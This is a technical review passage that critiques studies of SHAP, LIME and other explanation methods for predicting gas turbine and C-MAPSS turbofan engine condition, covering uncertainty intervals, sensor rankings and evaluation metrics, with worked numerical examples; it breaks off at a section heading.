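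Their headline error of 18.04% is for healthy data, and the error for full fouling is 18.13%. They compare this with errors for wind speeds and reactor coolant pumps, arguing that a percentage error can be compared between data sets because it does not depend on scale. But it does depend on where the scale has its zero. For healthy data, the true index averaged 0.591 and the predicted one 0.487, a difference of 18%. Converted back to power, the gap is about 300 kilowatts out of 13,300, or 2%.

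The predicted spread rose sharply when the input contained fouling. The last row of this table is calculated from the means and spreads, assuming normal distributions.

| Quantity | Healthy | Partial fouling | Full fouling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted index | 0.487 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| Aleatoric spread | 0.022 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| Reported 95% interval around the mean | ±0.07% | ±0.51% | ±0.62% |
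| 95% range for a single value | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.76 |

A spread nearly seven times the healthy level separates the fouled weeks from the healthy one, but the average index does not. Under full fouling, the average is only 0.013 below the healthy prediction and well above the limit of 0.37, although the hourly predictions fall into the abnormal range from about the fifth day of the week. The healthy prediction itself was off by 0.104, eight times that difference.

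The reported intervals are far narrower than the spreads because Nor and Muhammad calculated them as

mean ± Z × σ / √N,

where Z is about 1.96 for 95% and N is the number of sampled values. This formula describes how precisely the samples locate the mean. It does not describe where the turbine's condition will be. For a single future value the interval is mean ± Z × σ, without the division. To get ±0.62% from a spread of 0.147, N must be in the thousands, and drawing more samples from the same network would narrow the interval further without adding any information about the turbine.

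Nor and Muhammad's rule is to conclude that the turbine is failing only if the whole interval lies below the healthy region. The narrow intervals can meet this condition, but the range for a single value under full fouling, 0.19 to 0.76, includes almost the entire healthy region. In the healthy case, even the wider range, 0.44 to 0.53, misses the true average of 0.591. An ensemble of ten networks, which they used for epistemic uncertainty, came closer with an average of 0.565, an error of 4.37%, but its spread was only 0.002, so the true average was 13 spreads away. They nevertheless conclude from the low spreads that an operator can trust both the predictions and the explanations. They also interpret the spread of 0.147 as a sign of an anomaly, and the narrow interval calculated from it as a sign that the data resemble the training data.

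### How much of the agreement with physics is built in

Nor and Muhammad compared the SHAP values with the thermodynamic equations and concluded that both point to a faulty compressor. The target comes from one of these equations:

compressor power = air flow × specific heat × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature).

The network receives the compressor's outlet temperature and the outside temperature, which the model uses as the inlet temperature. The same model links the other inputs to these two. The network predicts the target for a later week, so it cannot simply copy the formula, but any accurate network would have to use readings that the physics connects to compressor power. The importance of these readings is therefore little evidence of which component is faulty.

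The comparison also seems flexible enough to fit any ranking. SHAP ranked the outlet temperature last even though it appears directly in the formula, which Nor and Muhammad explain by saying it is a by-product of the other readings. If SHAP had ranked it first, they could have explained that equally well by its place in the formula. To test their explanation, they would have needed to write down the expected ranking before running SHAP.

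The healthy and fouled rankings are almost the same. Outlet pressure comes first in both, and the only change is that gas generator speed and inlet temperature swap second and third place. The order of the inputs often changed from hour to hour during healthy running, so one swap in the overall ranking is weak evidence of a fault. The signs of the leading contributions changed more clearly, becoming steadily negative as fouling grew. But negative contributions mainly reflect a prediction below the baseline, which the predicted index already shows.

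Nor and Muhammad injected only one fault, compressor fouling, so a method that always ranked compressor pressure first would have seemed to identify the faulty component every time. Injecting power turbine erosion as well would show whether the explanation changes when a different component is damaged.

Their physical reasoning also has gaps. They argue that a lower outlet temperature is the only plausible cause of the falling compressor power, but the formula includes air flow, which fouling also reduces. And they print the outlet temperature as

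T₂ = T₁ + T₁ × η × [(P₂/P₁)^((γ−1)/γ) − 1],

where η is the compressor's efficiency, P₂/P₁ the pressure ratio and γ a property of the gas. The standard equation for a compressor divides by η. With inlet air at 300 kelvin, a pressure ratio of 15 and γ = 1.4, a fall in efficiency from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the standard temperature rise from 412 to 438 degrees. The printed formula gives a fall from 298 to 280 degrees, so a less efficient compressor would produce cooler air. This may be a misprint. If the simulation used the formula as printed, it would have given the fouled compressor the wrong temperature signature, and the outlet temperature is not among the five quantities whose errors they report.

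### Explaining every draw

Both studies applied SHAP to a single network that outputs the mean. A Bayesian network contains many plausible networks, and an engineer can explain each of them:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior.
2. Calculate the SHAP values for that network, with the same background data each time.
3. Repeat for many draws and report the range of values for every input.

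*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) applies this approach to image classifiers using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. It shows the explanation of each image at five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. Monte Carlo dropout can supply the draws, so the approach also works for networks without explicit weight distributions. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) generalizes the idea to any attribution method and combines the draws by their average, intersection or union. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), a study of ocean dynamics, suggests that confidence in an input's relevance grows if the relevance has the same sign in every draw.

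This can reveal uncertainty that the prediction hides. Suppose two sensors always read the same, both now read 3, and five draws of the model 100 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ have these weights:

| Draw | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | SHAP, sensor 1 | SHAP, sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 70 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 70 | −24 | −6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 70 | −15 | −15 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 70 | −6 | −24 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 0 | −30 |

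All five draws predict 70 flights, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Each sensor's SHAP value ranges from −30 to 0 across the draws, so the data do not determine which sensor the model should use. Nor and colleagues' advice to trust the explanation of a confident prediction fails here, because the draws agree on the prediction but their SHAP values differ widely.

Operators with an ordinary neural network can approximate the posterior after training. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) does this for networks that classify disturbances in electricity supply. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a width that depends on how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights change. The resulting explanations contain error from the approximation and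 from the limited number of draws, and taking more draws reduces only the second.

SHAP adds another source of variation because it usually samples subsets of the inputs. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) separated this sampling error from model uncertainty in Gaussian processes, which define a probability distribution over functions. For California house prices, the error bars from sampling were about equally wide for every input, while those from model uncertainty differed between inputs, and including both gave wider bars. An engineer who sees wide bars needs to know their source, since more computation reduces the sampling error but only more data or a better model would reduce the rest.

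The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. If KernelSHAP needs 200,000 runs of the model for one explanation, explaining 100 draws takes 20 million runs. This may be acceptable for a trained network that engineers consult once a week, but an hourly alarm would probably need a faster method or fewer inputs.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

The range of explanations does not directly show which readings make a prediction uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) connects the two through the covariance of the attributions, which measures whether two inputs' attributions rise and fall together from draw to draw. If the baseline is the same for all draws, local accuracy implies that the variance of the predictions is

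Var(prediction) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ),

where the sum includes every pair of inputs and each input paired with itself. Adding up one row of this covariance matrix gives an input's share of the variance.

In the five-draw example, each sensor's SHAP values have a variance of 122.4, and the covariance between the two sensors is −122.4. For each sensor, the variance and covariance add up to zero, which is correct because the predictions do not vary. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates such methods, uses a simpler version that keeps only the variances. That version would give each sensor 122.4, suggesting that both cause uncertainty even though the prediction has none. The paper notes that the variance of an input's attributions equals its contribution to the prediction's variance only under specific constraints. Engines are likely to violate these constraints because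 wear changes many sensor readings together.

The covariance method explains only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. To explain the aleatoric part, an engineer can apply SHAP to the predicted variance σ². Shapley values for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the values for each output, so the engineer can calculate SHAP values for the mean of the variances (aleatoric) and the variance of the means (epistemic), then add them to get SHAP values for the total variance.

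The two parts of the uncertainty require different actions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) examined which inputs most affect each kind of uncertainty. An input that strongly affects aleatoric uncertainty probably interacts with something nobody measured, so an operator might add a sensor. If an input strongly affects epistemic uncertainty, the operator should monitor it and try to keep it in the range where the model is confident.

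Several measures express uncertainty as one number, and SHAP can divide it among the inputs differently depending on the measure. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) changes the quantity SHAP divides, so that the values explain the spread of the predictive distribution as well as its mean, and adds a statistical test for whether an input's attributions are concentrated around zero. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists other choices, including the width of conformal intervals, the variance of predictions when inputs change, and the shift in the whole predictive distribution. The last can give credit to a reading that changes the mean but not the spread, so it would not show an operator why an alarm based on spread has sounded.

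An engineer could check the cause of the Angsi alarm without SHAP by replacing the null speed with a plausible value and rerunning the network. If the spread returned to normal, the dead sensor had caused the alarm. Attributing the variance would be more useful for slow wear, where several readings change together, but it can only divide up the uncertainty that the network outputs. In the healthy Angsi week, the ensemble's spread was 0.002 and its error was 0.026, so attributions of that spread would have explained less than a tenth of the error.

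## A turbofan study in which sensors overlap

Wear changes many of an engine's readings at once, so its sensors give overlapping information. In a study published by Cambridge University Press, a researcher tested whether SHAP gives the most credit to the sensors that engineers would have picked before training any model. The engines came from FD002, the simulated C-MAPSS fleet with six operating conditions and one fault type, a worn high-pressure compressor.

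The author randomly divided the 260 run-to-failure engines into 208 for training and 52 for testing, with all of an engine's flights in the same set. Most papers instead test on NASA's separate test set. The models used sensor readings but not the three operating settings. Of the 21 sensors, the author dropped four that hardly varied and two that were very noisy, which left 15.

The study compares two kinds of model built from decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Boosting had the lower RMSE, by between 0.0054 and 0.0087 (a 95% interval). If the RMSE is measured in flights, that difference is negligible. If the study rescaled remaining life to run from zero to one, with a cap of 125 flights, the difference is about one flight.

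To explain both models, the author used interventional TreeSHAP, which fills in missing readings from other engines regardless of the available ones.

### Three older measures of a good sensor

Engineers have long screened sensors with three scores between 0 and 1. Monotonicity measures how consistently a reading moves in one direction. For an engine with T flights and readings x₁ to x_T, it is

monotonicity = | Σ sign(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) | / (T − 1),

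where sign is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. If a reading rises on 150 of 199 steps and falls on the other 49, the score is 101/199, or 0.51. The formula ignores the size of each step, so noise can hide a clear trend. A temperature that climbs slowly over an engine's life but jumps up and down between flights will score close to zero unless somebody smooths it first.

Trendability measures how closely a reading follows a trend. In the FD002 study, it is the correlation between the reading and time, without its sign, averaged over the engines:

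trendability = average of | corr(x, t) |.

Prognosability measures whether engines fail at similar readings. If x₀ is an engine's first reading and x_f its last, then

prognosability = exp( − std(x_f) / mean | x_f − x₀ | ),

where the standard deviation and the mean are taken over all engines. A sensor scores close to 1 if its final readings differ little between engines compared with how far they moved during the engines' lives. Such a sensor would suit a simple rule that removes an engine when the reading reaches a fixed limit.

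Papers define trendability differently. *Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values* (Baptista, Goebel and Henriques, 2022) defines it as the lowest correlation between any two engines' records, after the records are stretched to equal length. If a reading falls and then rises along the same curve in every engine, this measure equals 1, while the correlation with time could be zero. A single unusual engine can greatly lower this measure but barely changes an average over 208 engines.

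### How a sensor with a low score came first

The author averaged the three scores for each sensor and compared the resulting ranking with the SHAP ranking, which orders sensors by the average size of their SHAP values. The rank correlation was 0.68 for gradient boosting and 0.64 for the random forest, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 15 sensors, a correlation of 0.68 means that a sensor's positions in the two rankings typically differ by three or four places. The 0.68 estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.88 even if the sensors were independent, and overlapping sensors provide less information.

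Sensors 4, 9, 11 and 15 had the best combined scores, and all four were in SHAP's top five. The author was most struck by sensor 15, which ranked first by SHAP despite very low prognosability. This sensor gives the bypass ratio, which compares the air that flows around the engine's core with the air that flows through it. The author concluded that SHAP had resolved an ambiguity in the older measures by showing that the model relied on the sensor's strong trend.

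Baptista and colleagues' results cast doubt on the low score. They removed noise from the readings in FD001, which has the same fault type but only one operating condition, and calculated the same three measures. The table shows their scores alongside the direction each reading moves as engines wear, which comes from *Remaining Useful Life Prognosis for Turbofan Engine Using Explainable Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

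| Sensor | Change with wear | Monotonicity, FD001 | Trendability, FD001 | Prognosability, FD001 | SHAP rank, FD002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, temperature behind the low-pressure turbine | rises | 88% | 96% | 94% | top five |
| 9, core speed | rises | 51% | 6% | 33% | top five |
| 11, static pressure at the high-pressure compressor's outlet | rises | 69% | 89% | 93% | top five |
| 13, corrected fan speed | rises | 80% | 77% | 69% | second |
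| 14, corrected core speed | falls | 68% | 7% | 31% | sixth |
| 15, bypass ratio | rises | 82% | 98% | 94% | first |

On FD001, the bypass ratio is one of the most prognosable sensors and the two core speeds (sensors 9 and 14) are the least. The FD002 study instead found the core speeds to be the most prognosable. By the prognosability formula, the FD001 scores imply that final bypass ratios differ between engines by about 6% of their average change over an engine's life, while final core speeds differ by about 112% of theirs.

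The different fleets and the noise removal could account for some of this reversal, but the FD002 study may also have confused prognosability with one of its components. Its prognosability plot shows each engine's range, |x_f − x₀|, and the author uses it to identify the most prognosable sensors. A sensor with a large range can still have low prognosability. Suppose one sensor starts at 0 and ends at 5 in every engine, while another starts at 0 and ends at +10 in half of them and −10 in the rest. The second has twice the range, but its prognosability is only exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for the first. If the author ranked sensors by range, the bypass ratio's low score doesn't show how consistent its final readings are, and there was no ambiguity for SHAP to resolve.

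Baptista and colleagues also applied the three measures to the SHAP values, treating each sensor's SHAP value as a signal that changes over an engine's life. They computed SHAP values for a linear regression, a simple neural network and an echo state network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. In every model, sensors that scored well tended to have SHAP values that also scored well. For monotonicity, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93 for the linear regression, 0.58 for the simple network and 0.71 for the echo state network. Baptista and colleagues took the steady behaviour of the SHAP values as a reason to trust these explanations.

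For the linear regression, this agreement is guaranteed, because a sensor's SHAP values over time are its readings rescaled and shifted, which leaves all three measures unchanged. A linear model with badly wrong coefficients would pass the same test, as long as none of them was zero. For the two networks, the lower correlations show that the SHAP values aren't just rescaled and shifted sensor readings, but they don't show whether the values describe the networks correctly.

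### Two engines near the end of life

The FD002 study includes force plots for two test engines close to failure. The model's estimate was below the baseline for both. For the first engine, sensors 11, 4 and 9 lowered the estimate, while the bypass ratio raised it. For the second, the bypass ratio strongly lowered the estimate, in line with the other sensors.

The author interprets the first plot in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the author says it reveals a vulnerability because an unusual bypass ratio drove the prediction, so the model might be right for the wrong reasons. In another, the author takes it as a sign of robustness because the model could use related sensors when the bypass ratio was unusual. The first interpretation doesn't fit the plot. The estimate was low even though the bypass ratio raised it, so other sensors must have lowered it. The plot doesn't establish robustness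 either, since the bypass ratio may still have made the estimate too high.

SHAP values alone cannot settle this, because they do not depend on the engine's true remaining life. A direct test would replace the unusual bypass ratio with a typical one from training engines whose other readings are similar, and run the model again. Suppose the engine has 12 flights left and the model predicts 25. If the replacement lowers the estimate to 14, the unusual reading caused most of the error. If the estimate stays near 25, something else caused most of it. If the model instead predicts 12 and the replacement lowers the estimate to 2, the unusual reading was useful information about that engine.

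One engine would not be enough to judge the model. The author could compare the model's errors on all the test flights where the bypass ratio disagrees with the related sensors with its errors on flights that have the same remaining life but no disagreement. To see how a faulty sensor would affect the predictions, the author could add an artificial drift to the bypass ratio alone and record how quickly the errors grow. Both tests need only the existing models and data.

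### Signs that run against the physics

According to the author, the SHAP summary plot shows that high readings of sensors 4 and 11 raise the predicted life. A separate plot shows that low bypass ratios strongly reduce it. All three effects are the reverse of what wear in C-MAPSS would suggest, since Hong and colleagues list all three readings as rising with wear. For example, compressor wear heats the gas behind the turbines, so a high temperature there should shorten the predicted life.

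"Compressor pressure" is ambiguous because the data include two pressures at the high-pressure compressor's outlet. Hong and colleagues list the total pressure (sensor 7) as falling with wear and the static pressure (sensor 11) as rising. High readings of sensor 7 should therefore raise the estimate of remaining life, but the FD002 study attributes this effect to sensor 11.

The six operating conditions could have reversed some of the signs. Altitude, speed and throttle change an engine's temperatures and pressures far more than wear does. The author scaled each sensor's readings by their average and spread over the engines' first 30 flights. If those flights mixed all six conditions, a high scaled temperature may mean only that the aircraft was flying low at full throttle. Since the models did not receive the operating settings, they would have had to infer the condition from the same sensors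 that indicate wear.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a sign. Suppose the operating condition shifts a temperature T and a pressure P by the same amount, while each unit of wear raises T by 1 and P by 0.5. The difference T − P then depends only on wear, and a model that takes 10 flights off the estimate for each unit of wear is

life = 100 − 20T + 20P.

The model is exactly right in every condition, but P has a positive coefficient because the model uses it to correct T for the operating condition. High pressures therefore get positive SHAP values even though wear raises the pressure. T keeps its expected negative sign. In any accurate model where some sensors have reversed signs, other sensors must outweigh them. They could still do so with three of the top five sensors reversed, but this is less likely.

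Two details suggest that the author had already removed the effect of the operating conditions. The four sensors dropped for hardly varying include the temperature and pressure at the fan inlet, which change with altitude and speed. Several sensors also correlated strongly with time, which would be unlikely if each flight's reading depended mainly on its altitude and throttle. Scaling the readings separately within each condition would explain both, though the author's description of the scaling doesn't mention this. It is a known step for C-MAPSS data, and *Degradation mode identification and remaining useful life prediction via an interpretable CNN* (2026) lists it among its keywords as "operating regime normalisation".

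If the author did scale the readings this way, the reversed signs need another explanation. A step in preparing the data may have inverted the sensor readings. The first force plot fits this idea. In it, sensors 4 and 11 lowered the estimate for an engine near failure. According to the summary plot, these sensors lower the estimate when their readings are low, but wear should have made the readings high. But a flight in a condition with low temperatures and pressures would produce the same pattern if the scaling had not removed the effects of flight conditions. In that case, the difference between the two engines' bypass ratios might also reflect different flight conditions instead of different wear.

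It is therefore unclear whether confounding or a reversed sign is responsible, but this would be easy to check because the code is public. Plotting the models' actual inputs against remaining life, separately for each operating condition, would show whether the sensors rise or fall with wear. Recalculating the SHAP values with background flights from the same condition would show whether the signs change.

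The author gave physical explanations for the results after seeing them. The bypass ratio lowered the estimate most when the ratio was low and the corrected fan speed was high. The author called this physically intuitive because the combination suggests high stress on the engine's core. The bypass ratio does not fall as these simulated engines wear out, so the explanation does not match their wear, although it sounds plausible. As with Nor and Muhammad's ranking, writing down the expected directions of the effects in advance would have made this a stricter check.

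### Credit for a group of signals

The author acknowledges that SHAP can spread credit over correlated sensors, such as the bypass ratio and the two compressor outlet pressures. Retraining the model without the bypass ratio would almost certainly shift its importance to the two pressures. The author argues that this strengthens the study's conclusion, because it suggests the model has learned the physical pattern of wear behind the whole group and uses the bypass ratio as a convenient stand-in.

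This reply reasonably describes what the model has learned about the fleet, but it does not make the model robust. As in the two-sensor example, a fault in the sensor that a model relies on will distort the estimate, even if other sensors carry the same information. Retraining without the bypass ratio would show that a different model could work without it, but that would not help an airline running the existing model.

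Credit assigned to a group of sensors may be too vague for someone choosing which part to inspect. The bypass ratio depends on both the fan and the core, so a change in it does not identify a part. The two outlet pressures seem to point to the high-pressure compressor, which is the worn part in every FD002 engine. Because the worn part never varies, this match is as weak a test as Nor and Muhammad's single injected fault. The author describes FD002 as having several fault types, but NASA's catalogue and Hong and colleagues both list one. Testing FD003 and FD004, which also include fan faults, would show whether a group's credit changes with the damaged part. The author recommends testing the other subsets and expects SHAP to agree more strongly with the older measures on FD001 and perhaps less strongly on FD004.

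The same part was damaged in the FD002 study and two earlier ones, but their top-ranked inputs differed, which shows how easily the ranking of overlapping sensors can change. Hong and colleagues, who were among the first to apply SHAP to C-MAPSS engines, used a deep network on FD001. Their top two inputs were phi, the ratio of fuel flow to static compressor pressure, and that pressure itself. Nor and colleagues, also using FD001, ranked a compressor outlet pressure first, while the FD002 study ranked the bypass ratio first.

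Hong and colleagues compared their SHAP ranking with one from an earlier regression tree, which ranked phi, total compressor pressure and the flow of cooling air to the low-pressure turbine highest. In the SHAP ranking, phi came first and the cooling air flow eleventh. They gave more weight to their own ranking because their network's RMSE was 10.41 cycles, compared with 36.08 for the tree. Lower error is a good reason to prefer a model, but it does not show that one of two interchangeable sensors is physically more important than the other.

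Hong and colleagues also suggested that positive SHAP values identify components whose proper care could preserve the engine's life, which treats an input's contribution to a prediction as a cause. For engine 41, their plot shows the engine pressure ratio as one of three inputs that lowered the estimate. That ratio is constant in FD001, so its SHAP value should be zero, and the label is probably wrong. They caution that SHAP explains a prediction and is not an absolute guide to managing real engines.

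### Networks of interacting sensors

A ranking cannot show whether two sensors affect the estimate separately or only in combination. SHAP interaction values can. With two inputs, the interaction is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where v is the model's output when only the listed readings are available. Take the model 100 − 10x₁ − 5x₂ − 2x₁x₂, with both readings at 3 and a background of zero. The output is 100 with neither reading, 70 with the first, 85 with the second and 37 with both. The interaction is 37 − 70 − 85 + 100 = −18, so 18 of the 63 lost flights come from the two readings being high together. With more inputs, the method averages this difference over sets of the other inputs.

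The FD002 study looked for interactions less directly, by plotting the bypass ratio's SHAP values against its readings and colouring each point by a second sensor. The SHAP values varied even between flights with the same bypass ratio. For an interventional method, this means that the model combines the bypass ratio with another input. The colours do not prove that the second sensor is that input, because it may only be correlated with the real one. The study similarly warns that the pattern probably mixes a learned interaction with physical correlation.

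In *Integrating Network Theory and SHAP Analysis for Enhanced RUL Prediction in Aeronautics*, Alomari, Baptista and Andó (2024) turned interaction values into a diagram. They used 44 simulated engines from four N-CMAPSS data sets and trained a deep network to estimate remaining life. In the diagram, each input is a circle whose size reflects its average SHAP value, and thicker lines connect inputs with stronger interactions. An algorithm then groups strongly linked inputs. The strongest links include those between core speed and two turbine temperatures, and between the temperature behind the low-pressure turbine and the aircraft's speed.

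The researchers interpret the link between temperature and aircraft speed as a sign that faster flight may require different thermal management. A simpler explanation is that the model corrects the temperature for flight conditions, in which case the link would give a mechanic no reason to suspect a particular part.

The diagram also shows interactions that Alomari and colleagues calculated on a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the deep network making the predictions. They do not report how closely the two models agree. Even close agreement would not guarantee the same links, because when sensors overlap, a surrogate can match the network's estimates while using different sensors.

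Anyone planning an inspection from such a diagram would also have to check its labels. Alomari and colleagues describe the input P50 as the pressure at the fan outlet, but in NASA's numbering, position 50 is behind the low-pressure turbine, at the other end of the engine.

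## Tests of whether explanations of engine life hold up

Studies of C-MAPSS engines have ranked different sensors as most important, but they explained different models, which may have relied on different sensors. Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction by the same model. Three experiments on simulated engines, two from 2023 and one from October 2026, tried to measure how good such explanations are.

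### Two methods, two top sensors

Kundu and Hoque trained four models on C-MAPSS data and explained their predictions with SHAP, LIME and Anchor. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an engine's readings, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Anchor looks for a rule, such as "sensor 4 is at most 1,394 and sensor 11 is below 48", under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

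The study's most accurate model was a small neural network. For one FD001 engine with 114 cycles left, it predicted 111.87 cycles. According to SHAP, core speed (sensor 9) lowered the estimate the most, but according to LIME, static pressure at the high-pressure compressor's outlet (sensor 11) did.

SHAP and LIME can rank sensors differently and both be correct, because SHAP divides up the difference from an average engine, while LIME estimates how the prediction would respond to a small change. Suppose a model's estimate is 100 − 10x₁ − 2x₂, the background readings average zero, and an engine's sensors read x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The SHAP values are −10 and −20, so sensor 2 ranks first. If LIME fits its formula to readings close to this engine's, it finds slopes of −10 and −2, so sensor 1 ranks first.

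In this case, though, the plots may not explain the same thing. Kundu and Hoque converted the SHAP scores from log-odds to probabilities, which makes sense for a classifier but not for a model that predicts a number of cycles. They had also trained a version of each model to sort engines into good, moderate and warning conditions, so SHAP may have explained that version. The LIME plot gives the exhaust temperature (sensor 4) as 1,409.08, but the Anchor rule for supposedly the same prediction covers only temperatures up to 1,394.23. Kundu and Hoque also list sensor 11 both among the readings that raised the estimate in the LIME plot and among those that lowered it.

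Ndao, Youness and colleagues give better evidence of disagreement in *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance*. They used LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X to explain one LSTM's estimate for engine 20 in FD004. L2X trains a selector to pick the few inputs that carry the most information about the prediction.

| Method | Most important inputs for engine 20 |
|---|---|
| LIME | temperature behind the low-pressure turbine, static pressure at the high-pressure compressor's outlet, cooling air to the high-pressure turbine, temperature at the low-pressure compressor's outlet |
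| KernelSHAP | bypass ratio, bleed enthalpy, cooling air to each of the two turbines |
| L2X | temperature at the high-pressure compressor's outlet, temperature behind the low-pressure turbine, corrected core speed |

For engine 20, the lists from LIME and KernelSHAP share one input, and those from KernelSHAP and L2X share none. *LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, handles disagreement by keeping only the sensors that all four of its attribution methods rank in the top five. That rule would leave no sensors for engine 20. Even when methods agree, they may all be wrong, for example if they all compare the engine with the same unsuitable reference.

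### What a trust score rewards

Kundu and Hoque wanted to help engineers choose between disagreeing methods. They scored each method on ten randomly chosen test samples, using four measures:

- Fidelity is the share of an explanation's top inputs that are also among the model's true top inputs.
- Identity measures whether identical cases get identical explanations.
- Stability is the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the readings, so lower is better.
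- Consistency measures how similar the explanations are for different models.

They then ranked the methods on each measure and merged the rankings into a "trust score" in two ways. A Borda count gives a method more points the higher it ranks on each measure. Kemeny aggregation finds the ranking that differs least overall from the individual rankings.

Only fidelity concerns whether an explanation is right, and it requires a list of the model's true top inputs. A linear model's coefficients could supply one, but a neural network has no such list, which is why people use SHAP or LIME. Kundu and Hoque do not explain where their list came from. Their fidelity of 0.998 for SHAP is also hard to reconcile with their formula. With ten samples and at most 25 inputs, any imperfect score must be at least 1/250, or 0.004, below 1, so it can be no higher than 0.996.

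An explanation that ignores the model can still score well on the other three measures, which are identity, stability and consistency. For example, an invented method that attributes every prediction entirely to sensor 9 would get perfect scores on all three, because its explanations never change. The table adds this method to the scores that Kundu and Hoque report for the neural network on ten further FD001 samples. The last row is a Borda count, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

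| Measure | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Always sensor 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (higher is better) | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.913 | assumed lowest |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.351 | 0.328 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Identity (higher is better) | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.094 | 1 |
| Borda points | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

A useless method can get the highest trust score. The score therefore shows which method does best on the chosen measures, but not whether any method has identified the sensors the model uses.

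Stability depends on the units of the scores, so halving a method's scores halves its stability value even though the ranking of the sensors stays the same. The LIME plot's scale runs to ±50 and the SHAP plot's to ±0.2, so comparing their stability without rescaling would favour SHAP. High consistency is not always desirable, because two models that use different sensors should get different explanations.

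The trust score also changed between batches of FD001 samples, favouring SHAP for the first ten and LIME for another ten. If the table covers the second of these batches, the change is puzzling, because SHAP leads there on three of the four measures and would beat LIME by 7 points to 5 in a Borda count of the three real methods.

### Five methods on one network

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five explanation methods on a convolutional network with 1.5 million parameters, which had come third in a 2021 competition to predict remaining life from N-CMAPSS data. They explained the network's estimates for 256 windows of data not used in training. Each explanation is a heat map with a score for every signal at every time step.

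Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested layer-wise relevance propagation, saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which all use the network's internal workings. A saliency map is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Grad-CAM takes a convolutional layer's maps of where each learned pattern occurs, weights each map by how strongly the output responds to that pattern, adds the maps together and stretches the result to the size of the input.

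They measured stability differently from Kundu and Hoque. For each window, they listed its distance from every other window and its heat map's distance from every other heat map. Stability is the rank correlation between the two lists, so it is close to 1 if similar windows get similar maps. Selectivity is how much the prediction error grows as the highest-scoring inputs are removed. Coherence is the change in error when the unimportant inputs are removed.

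| Method | Replacement for a missing segment | Identity | Stability | Selectivity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | none | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.196 |
| LIME | zero | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 | 0.160 |
| SHAP | zero | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.152 |
| SHAP | one | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| SHAP | segment's own average | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.582 | 0.120 |
| SHAP | normal random noise | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.581 | 0.116 |
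| Saliency map | none | 1.000 | 0.055 | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| Relevance propagation | none | 1.000 | −0.037 | 0.599 | 0.180 |

SHAP's stability is 0.226 when zeros replace a missing segment and 0.033 when the segment's own average does. Because the data are scaled so that zero is each signal's average, replacing a segment with zeros removes a steady rise caused by wear. The segment's own average leaves that rise in place, so SHAP gives the reading almost no credit for it. The remaining scores reflect small fluctuations within segments and any random variation in the calculation, so two similarly worn engines can get very different attribution maps.

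Replacing a segment with its average involves no chance, so explaining the same window twice should give the same map, as it did when segments were replaced with zeros. But the identity score was 0.000, and the other scores were almost the same as those for random noise. The calculation may have included a random step that the paper does not describe. If so, the low stability is partly an artifact of the software.

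Solís-Martín and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was the best method because it had the highest value on five of eight measures. It tied with several other methods on two of the five, identity and separability (whether different windows get different maps). Two more were coherence and congruency (how much coherence varies between windows). By the definition of coherence, a low value is better, since removing unimportant inputs should barely change the error, and Ndao and colleagues treat low values of both measures as better. By that standard, Grad-CAM was the worst method on both, so stability was the only measure on which it clearly won.

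The two teams also interpret a measure called acumen in opposite ways. Solís-Martín and colleagues introduced it to check that an important input becomes unimportant once its value has been replaced. Ndao and colleagues use the same formula but say it checks that the input stays important. They also found that, among their six measures, stability sometimes moved in the opposite direction to acumen and completeness, although all three were supposed to rise as explanations improved.

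Grad-CAM's stability of 0.653 does not show that its maps are right, because a heat map that copied the sensor readings would have a stability of 1 without using the network. The researchers also gave Grad-CAM more chances to score well. They searched 121 combinations of two settings for it and tried every convolutional layer, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods. Both LIME and SHAP with zeros did better than Grad-CAM on selectivity, the measure closest to faithfulness.

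### Deleting the highlighted readings

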